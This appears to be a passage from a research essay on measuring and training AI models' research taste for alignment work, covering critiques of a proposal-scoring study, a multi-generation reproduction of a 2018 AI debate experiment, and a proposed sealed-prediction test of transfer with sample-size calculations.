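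Readers criticized several parts of the study, including how it checked whether models recognized a paper. The author had simply asked them, and excluded two models from the results for the third paper because they seemed to recognize it. But one reader pointed out that one of the two came out before the paper did. Older models may have answered yes without good reason. The author accepted that this was a poor check and ran another, which asked models to name a paper's authors. No model could name any for the third paper.

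The same reader worried more about the small number of papers and runs, and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' best work. He also doubted that most research consists of a main finding and the experiments needed to support it. Authors can often justify several directions, so it is hard to mark a model down for choosing a different one. He preferred to test models only on experiments that "have to be run" before anyone should believe the main claim.

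One model suggested reversing the recipe experiment, so that the fish recipes were harmless and the others poisonous, to see whether the effect depended on that cue. It got no credit because the authors had not run that experiment. This scoring has the same weakness as Trehan and Chopra's comparison with authors' stated future work, since nobody knows whether the authors chose well.

The study also did not measure how well models choose a few experiments from many, which is the main purpose of research taste, because a model with 64 attempts does not have to choose. The judge ignored the result that a model expected, so a proposal counted as a match even if it predicted the opposite of what the authors found.

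### Are the feedback loops too long?

Some researchers think that no such exercise will teach taste. They believe that only years of use by other people can show whether an idea mattered, and that even peer review comes too early. If they are right, judges built from language models, human preferences or simulated research would all be poor substitutes for that evidence, and there would be too little useful feedback for training.

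One reply is that a task can look impossible to verify simply because the attempts at it are bad. In an experiment that illustrates this, 12 language models released over about three years each made three attempts to reproduce a test of AI debate from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the test, a small image classifier learns to recognize handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the classifier decides who wins. A search algorithm chooses the players' moves by looking ahead through possible games.

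The experimenter listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 soon produced nonsense. GPT-3.5 could define the classifier, but even GPT-4 got neither the classifier nor the game right. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search, in one attempt out of three. The programs from o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two players cooperate instead of competing.

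Most attempts succeeded from GPT-5 onwards, and all three did with GPT-5.6. Someone who had recorded only success or failure would have seen almost no successes for years and then a sudden jump, although the count of requirements had been rising since GPT-3.5.

The experimenter also drew a lesson about training. In 2023, checking these programs against the list would have shown almost no difference between them, because every attempt was hopeless, so the task would have seemed unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Once models could write partly correct programs, the same list separated better attempts from worse ones. Research proposals might be at a similar stage, with models improving in ways that don't show when proposals are only judged "not good enough".

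The example is encouraging for tasks like designing an experiment, where an expert could list what a good answer needs. But it covers only one task, and the experimenter could write the 14 requirements because the original paper had shown a correct answer. Nobody can write such a list for a safety assessment of a system unlike any before it. Better attempts at the assessment would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because small errors, such as a missing minus sign, are harder to spot than nonsense.

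The complaint about long feedback loops is also too general. It does not apply to alignment questions that resolve in days, and backtesting partly answers it for slower ones. It is strongest for questions whose answers will come too late, because training on outcomes can help with those only if judgment learned on other questions transfers to them.

### How to test transfer

An experiment could test this by training a model on outcomes in one area and scoring its predictions in another. The model would learn from ordinary machine-learning results, such as which of two methods performed better or how much a change helped, with all alignment papers removed. A second copy would train on the same questions with randomly assigned answers, to show how much of any improvement comes from practice with the format.

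Both copies would then make predictions about alignment projects that are about to start. Some questions should resolve quickly, such as whether a method will lower the rate of deception on a named benchmark. Others should take longer, such as whether the method still works on a model ten times larger, or whether another group has adopted it after 18 months. An outside party would keep the predictions sealed until the results are known, so that nobody could change them or steer a project towards them. Experienced alignment researchers would predict the outcomes of the same projects.

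The result could be expressed as the share of the improvement that carries over:

transfer = (trained − control, on alignment) / (trained − control, on machine learning).

If the trained copy scores 75% on machine-learning questions and the control scores 62%, the gain is 13 points. If they score 64% and 60% on alignment questions, the gain is 4 points, and the transfer is 4/13, or about 0.31. The human forecasts would also show how often researchers are right when they agree, which TASTE cannot show.

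The main obstacle is the number of projects. Let δ be the true difference in accuracy between the two copies and d the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

questions. With d = 0.3, a difference of ten points takes about 230 questions and one of five points about 940. Asking several questions about each project would help, but less than it seems, because their answers are related.

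Bowkis and colleagues suggest a faster version, which would compare different kinds of training by how well the resulting models handle research problems that were completed after their knowledge cutoff. Older, weaker models would have more such problems to work on, but they might fail to transfer a skill that a stronger model would transfer. The method also has the usual problems of backtesting, especially leakage and missing data on failures.

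Clymer proposes such tests, as do Bowkis and colleagues, but neither reports having run one. The closest results come from Mule and colleagues and Tong and colleagues, who found gains in fields outside the training data, and from Wang and colleagues, who found gains between pretraining environments. None of these studies trained a model on outcomes from outside alignment and then scored its sealed predictions about alignment projects.

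A good result would directly support using the model on alignment questions that resolve. Using it on questions that never resolve would still be an extrapolation, but researchers could better judge that extrapolation by measuring how the benefit of training changes with delay. If training helps by ten points on questions that resolve in a month, six on those that take half a year and two on those that take two years, there is little reason to trust the model on questions that never resolve. A failure to transfer even to the quickest questions would be more conclusive, because they are the most similar to the training questions.

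The test should also include questions about groups of projects, since a safety assessment has to combine many findings. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing models on sets of correlated events for this reason. Suppose five projects rely on the same assumption and each has an 80% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if their outcomes are independent, but 20% if the assumption determines whether they all succeed or all fail. A model could correctly give each project an 80% chance of success and still estimate the chance that all five fail at 0.03% when it is 20%.
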